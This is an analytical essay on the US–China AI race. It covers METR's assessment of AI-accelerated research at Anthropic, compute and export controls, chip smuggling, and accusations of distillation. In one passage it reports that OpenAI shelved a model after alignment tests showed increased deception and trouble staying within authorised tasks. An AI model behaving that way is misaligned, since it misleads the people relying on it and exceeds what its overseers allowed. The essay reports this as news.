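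The result depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

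An earlier Anthropic document estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no other change in pace, but that the internal scores rule this out.

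METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and it can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, by Zvi's account, METR's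 team had not expected a large speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, part of the speed-up comes from know-how that rivals don't have yet, and rivals could speed up too if it leaked.

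METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

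### What Claude does and what people still do

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is weak evidence because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even if the true share is half as large, it rose very quickly. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

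Staff report even larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

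Choosing which goals to pursue may be the hardest part of research to speed up, because AI does it worst. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. That weakness is shrinking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

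METR studied only Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess from early 2026 that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. None of these figures covers DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, so they don't show whether Chinese research has sped up less, or at all. This gap is serious because the effect on the race depends on the difference in speedup between the two countries.

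### Whether faster research widens the lead

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If the pace doubled, the same six-month lag would be 14 points, or a year of progress at the earlier pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a threefold acceleration as fitting a year of progress at the earlier pace into every four months. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal 18 months of progress at the earlier pace.

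We can't infer from that how many months apart the two countries would reach AGI. Suppose AGI is 28 points above the leader's current level, the follower starts 7 points behind the leader, and speeding up raises a country's pace from 14 points a year to 28.

| Who speeds up | Leader reaches AGI after | Follower reaches AGI after | Lag at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
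| Both, immediately | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| Leader immediately, follower six months later | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months |

So acceleration can triple the lag or halve it, depending on whether the follower speeds up too. The leader still finishes first in every row, but a delay or a lucky breakthrough elsewhere could much more easily erase a three-month lag.

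The argument for a growing lead is that a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that model helps even more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. A company that keeps its best model private gets this help first, and rivals never get some of its models. Companies can also use far more of their own AI than customers do. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much compute.

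In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if the company's overall rate of progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats progress as coming from both better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Her own range is about two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

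Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model (called Cobb-Douglas) in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She thinks the process could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

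The same formula shows why the lead might not grow ever faster. Doubling labour again, without more chips for experiments, would speed up discovery by only about 40%, and that gain would shrink over time if ideas keep getting harder to find. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

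Human work can also become the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has examined why much faster coding may not speed up research as much. If coding takes half of a project's time and other necessary work takes the rest, even instant coding only doubles the project's speed. If AI also took over the other work, compute would matter even more, which would favour whichever country has more chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a scenario of full self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace.

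Companies sell most of their models, which also limits the lead. A Chinese laboratory whose own model is four months behind can presumably use it to speed up its research about as much as American laboratories could four months earlier. This is close to the third row of the table, in which the follower gets the same boost later and the lag in months does not change.

The public scores so far look more like the second or third row than the fourth. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was about five points behind the best released American model in July 2026, roughly the same gap as Kimi K2 Thinking had in November 2025. Both sides gained about 12 points in between. If American research had doubled in speed while Chinese research kept its old pace, the gap should have widened noticeably in those eight months. It could still have widened without showing in the public scores if American companies were holding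 back more by July than in November. But there is little evidence yet that AI-run research is already widening the United States' lead over China.

### Delays that companies choose

American companies have also started to slow themselves down. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

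Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. At the doubled pace, losing six weeks of progress would be like losing almost three months at the old pace. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponement in December and found that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

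Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait directly affects the feedback loop, and with a new internal model every month or two, as in the summer and autumn of 2026, it would take up a noticeable share of the time each model is the company's best.

OpenAI's main delay was to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

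Shelving a release makes the American lead look smaller without necessarily reducing it, because the developer still has the model and has learned from building it. The same is true of Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Postponing training can reduce the real lead, but only if other American companies don't move ahead in the meantime. If all the American companies stopped for four months, a Chinese company four months behind could catch up by matching their earlier pace. Anthropic's six-week pause is much more limited, since it involves only one company and research is continuing.

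## How many chips each side has, and what export controls have changed

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute that companies have bought since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so it isn't obvious how much the chips matter.

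### How researchers count chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is not very useful. Researchers usually convert counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that most laboratories used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method uses theoretical speed, and a chip with slow memory or bad software does less work in practice. Both problems are worse for Chinese chips.

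Most chip counts start from sales. Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits the revenue in Nvidia's and AMD's filings among their different chips and divides by an estimated price. The count depends heavily on that price, since a billion dollars buys 40,000 chips at $25,000 each but about 33,000 at $30,000. For Google's chips, the documentation uses the filings of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch's ranges mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

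You et al. have to combine outside analysts' estimates for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and those estimates differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the broker Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the US Commerce Department said 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. You et al. settled on 800,000.

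A chip may sit in a warehouse for months after it is sold. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

Customs records help to show which country the chips went to, but World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that their product categories combine AI chips with ordinary processors and PCs. The importing and exporting countries' records don't always match either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia.

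Satellite images provide a check on individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. The researchers estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment, and judged whether it was running from signs such as water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the blur of moving fans. One building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Together they hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents and use 170 megawatts. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch's November report on the site.

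Overhead images don't show which chips are inside a building or how full the racks are. Epoch assumed the racks were 76% full, based on a reported figure for the area. Researchers also miss some sites altogether, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats totals of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent out many of these systems over the internet.

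China's estimated share of the world's AI computing power can double depending on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch puts the share at 10% rather than 5%, and smuggling probably explains most of that difference. Epoch's estimates imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is 6% of the world total of 20 million. Adding its central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, brings the share to about 9%.

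### Why a Chinese institute put China first

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published very different shares in a 2021 white paper. According to The Hindu, the paper gave China 52% of the world's "smart" computing power, the kind used for AI, and the United States 19%.

CAICT's method probably explains much of this. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* is based on server shipments, including 500,000 AI servers that China shipped in six years. This count can include many old, slow machines. It may also miss the servers that Google and other American companies build for themselves with their own chips. Both papers also came out before ChatGPT, so they missed nearly all the chips that American companies have bought since.

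Chinese officials no longer say that China is ahead. The country's National Data Administration ranked it second in AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to Li's *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Those shares seem to cover all kinds of computing, which would understate the American lead in AI chips.

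The official Chinese figure for the country's AI computing capacity is roughly in line with Epoch's estimate. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, where an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, as is conventional, an H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop, and the total is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The same conversion gives 1.6 million for the end of 2025, when Epoch's estimate was about 2 million.

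### How China makes its own chips

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in the speed of its chips and the number it makes. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend on 4-bit operations. The gap per dollar is smaller. If an Ascend costs $20,000, which is a guess, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much work for the same money.

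Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It already sells a system that links 384 chips at high speed, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it planned one with 8,192 for the end of 2026. But chips at opposite ends of such a big system have to share connections, which can get congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well it works.

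The Chinese company SMIC manufactures the chips. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, a process called lithography, and the finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the same layer several times to get fine detail. This is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

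The tightest limit in 2026 is memory. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so the best ones have stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of tiny connections. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity.

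Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in short supply. Another 750,000 will use slower ordinary memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The table gives Epoch's central estimates, in H100-equivalents.

| Year and assumption | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
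|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | just under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 2028 output | 12 to 18% |

Epoch considers the third row implausible because the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion. The table covers only one company on each side, and adding the others would probably make China look worse. Chinese firms such as Cambricon and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Google received about 2 million H100-equivalents of its own chips through Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI chips*), more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

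The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, because a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is 88 million, nearly what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But a hundredfold increase in a year isn't going to happen, so the disagreement matters little in practice.

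The balance of compute after 2030 is much less certain. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI by then, because it might have mastered EUV lithography while American companies run short of power. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of compute will rise to about 15% by 2031, but it measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share. If AGI arrives before 2030, these later changes will have little effect on who builds it first.

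### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

Nearly all the advanced chips that American laboratories use come from TSMC, mostly from its factories in Taiwan. China claims the island, and a Chinese blockade would cut off most of American companies' supply of new chips. SMIC could keep producing for Huawei, at least until it ran out of imported parts and materials.

The chips already in American data centres would keep working during a blockade. Nvidia should make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million when added to the 20 million that existed before. If the United States has 72% of those, it has about 31 million. Huawei would need decades to catch up at a million H100-equivalents a year, or two or three years at the optimistic rate for 2030. A blockade in the next couple of years would therefore stop American compute from growing but would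 not put China ahead, while one in the 2030s could be much more dangerous to the American lead.

Blocking Taiwan would also hurt China's economy. Epoch AI used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the estimate covers whole economies, including chips for cars, phones and washing machines, rather than AI laboratories alone. Losing the supply of new top-end chips would almost certainly hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones.

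### Export controls since 2022

The United States started restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

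In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would consider such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that sellers had to show that the exports wouldn't leave American customers short, that the buyers had proper screening procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

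On November 19, 2026, a House committee published the export licence records. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them by May 11, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On paper, each chip is at least as fast as an H100, so together they would have given China about as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

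The records list these chips as "Approved, not shipped", and most probably never arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report from May that none had reached a buyer. It also says a Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

Deliveries then picked up for a while. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China.

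It is unclear how much of the shortfall Beijing caused. Its restrictions on the H20 suggest that it would rather have Chinese companies buy from Huawei, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects it to keep using such restrictions to create demand for domestic chips. But Nvidia also blames American restrictions. Its statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, refers to "strict conditions and limited volumes".

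Export controls have changed where China gets its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source, measured by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI compute, according to the best available estimate. Epoch AI estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have supplied most of the country's compute.

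Epoch combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One starts from court cases and press investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. All the alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

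The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch used 25% as its central guess, partly because that is a typical figure for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It is somewhat reassuring that the two methods agree, but both depend on press reports and may include some of the same chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal as of April 2026. These chips aren't counted in China's 10% share, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many there are. They could be important, since renting is much easier than smuggling.

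On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department closed this route as well, according to Freedom Bunker. If the new rule works, Chinese laboratories have lost both of their main legal ways to use new Nvidia chips in the same week. They can still use Huawei chips, smuggled chips and the chips they already own.

China's share of the world's compute is therefore likely to fall. If it started 2026 with 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and gains 880,000 from Huawei and another half a million from smuggling and imports, it would end the year with about 3.4 million. Nvidia alone adds 23 million to the world total, so China's share would fall from 10% to about 8%. Counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would lower it further.

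### Whether compute decides who is first

We can express the gap in chips as a lag, like the gap in models. If the stock of compute grows by a factor of k each year, a country with one-seventh as much as the leader is this many years behind:

log 7.2 / log k

Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gap (72% divided by 10%) amounts to a lag of 2.2 years. The total stock tripled in 2025, and using that rate instead gives 1.8 years. So China is about two years behind in chips but only around four months behind in models, judging by Kimi K3 on Epoch's index. If compute alone decided how good a country's models were, the two lags would be about the same.

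The American laboratories with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models either. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though much of that ran Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, and Anthropic over 1 million. Anthropic's models have nonetheless been at or near the top on most tests in 2026. xAI had so much spare capacity that it agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic. Having twice as many chips as a rival evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, though having seven times as many might still help a lot.

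It helps to separate what laboratories use the chips for, because scarcity doesn't affect every use equally.

China could manage a single large training run. Training a model like OpenAI's Astra could plausibly take 250,000 H100-equivalents three months. Huawei's Horinger site could do the same amount of work in about nine months, if its chips and software were reliable enough to keep a run going that long. China as a whole has enough chips for several such runs at once, but they belong to different companies in different places, and most are already in use for other work.

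Experiments are a bigger problem, because researchers try out many ideas on smaller models before a big run, and most of those ideas fail. Cotra's square-root formula implies that a country with as many researchers as the United States but one-seventh of the compute would make discoveries at 37% of the American rate. Yet Chinese models kept pace with American ones on Epoch's index in the eight months to July 2026. Either Chinese laboratories get some of their progress from something other than their own experiments, or the formula overstates how much experiments matter.

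The third use is running finished models for customers, which competes with research for the same chips. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on AI computing services, cites a forecast that this would take 72.6% of China's AI compute by 2025, leaving 27.4% for training. Of 2 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 550,000 for all the country's training runs and experiments, a third of what OpenAI used for all purposes. But the report also says that more than 70% of current demand still comes from training, which conflicts with the forecast, so the real number could be well over a million. Either way, Chinese companies are short of chips, as Moonshot showed when it paused new subscriptions.

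The case that export controls hold China back is strongest for experiments and for serving users. Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, refusing to sell them sets Chinese laboratories back by about two years of domestic production.

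The opposing argument is that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories better. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to more efficient open-weight models, and says that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train them. Export controls also give Huawei customers it wouldn't otherwise have, who find faults in its software and help fix them. Nvidia's software became so good in roughly the same way.

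There is some evidence that Chinese companies are training models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But the practice seems uncommon, or at least companies don't often disclose it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site in May 2026, and Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to state in its documentation that it had trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

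I don't think the efficiency argument is much evidence that China will be first. Chinese laboratories publish many of their efficient methods, and an American company can use them on far more chips. An efficiency trick gives China a lasting advantage only if it stays secret or works better with few chips than with many. The argument about Huawei is better, because a domestic chip industry would be a gain that the United States couldn't copy or take away. But the gain would come slowly, and Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030.

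Kimi K3 is the best evidence that compute matters less than people expected. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, built it in a country with a tenth of the world's AI chips. A laboratory can follow the leaders closely without a large staff or a home country that has the most compute.

But Moonshot had the cheaper task of following American companies. It could see which of their approaches had worked, and it may have trained on the outputs of their models, so it could skip many of their failed experiments. A company trying to reach AGI first has no leader to learn from. K3 may also have needed many chips, since it is a very large model and even a company with a staff of 300 can rent an enormous amount of hardware.

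The export controls haven't had a fair test yet. For most of the time since 2022, Chinese companies could buy the H20, rent better chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and Huawei had a stockpile of foreign memory chips. All of these sources except smuggling have now stopped or are running out. If the shortage slows Chinese laboratories, the effect should start to appear in the models they release in 2027 and 2028.

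## How much Chinese laboratories gain from American work

A laboratory that is behind can learn from the leader's published research and open-weight models, train on the outputs of models the leader sells (distillation), or steal trained models and trade secrets. All three shorten a lag, but a laboratory needs further work of its own to take the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a laboratory short of compute can overtake the frontier only by finding new methods faster than its richer rivals. So if China's lag is small mostly because its laboratories copy, the small lag is weak evidence of who will build AGI first.

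### Published methods

Most of the big ideas behind today's models came from American companies with a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the formulas that predict how much they improve with scale, and the first reasoning models.

Laboratories copy each other's methods quickly, even when the inventor publishes few details. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But according to Epoch AI, even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

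Methods also flow from China to the United States. DeepSeek published two well-known ones. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a way of training models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

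Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight attempts are correct, the correct attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to estimate how well the first should do, which used more memory and compute.

GRPO's adoption is the easiest to trace. Nvidia used it to train its largest Llama-Nemotron model in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained its Olmo 3 models with a method based on it. OpenAI and Anthropic say too little about their methods for outsiders to know whether they use it.

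American companies also learn from the outputs of Chinese models. The start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

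Distillation replaces only part of the training. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then imitates good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then attempts problems and gets rewards for solving them (reinforcement learning). Another model's answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

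DeepSeek's experiments show how well a model can imitate a stronger one. The company trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, a method called distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

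### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported far more.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
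|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

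Anthropic used internet addresses, account details and the timing of requests to identify who was behind the February campaigns. It says some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. The company also advocates tighter export controls, and the accusations support its case.

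OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide it (Taipei Times, 2026). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

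Google's position is less clear. In April, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee on China that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. But when Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning, it attributed such attempts to researchers and companies "globally".

In an April 23 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). In July he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, names six companies and calls distillation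 the core of their development strategy.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the outputs of American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. Either the dates or the list of models must be wrong, so the advisory's other details may also be unreliable.

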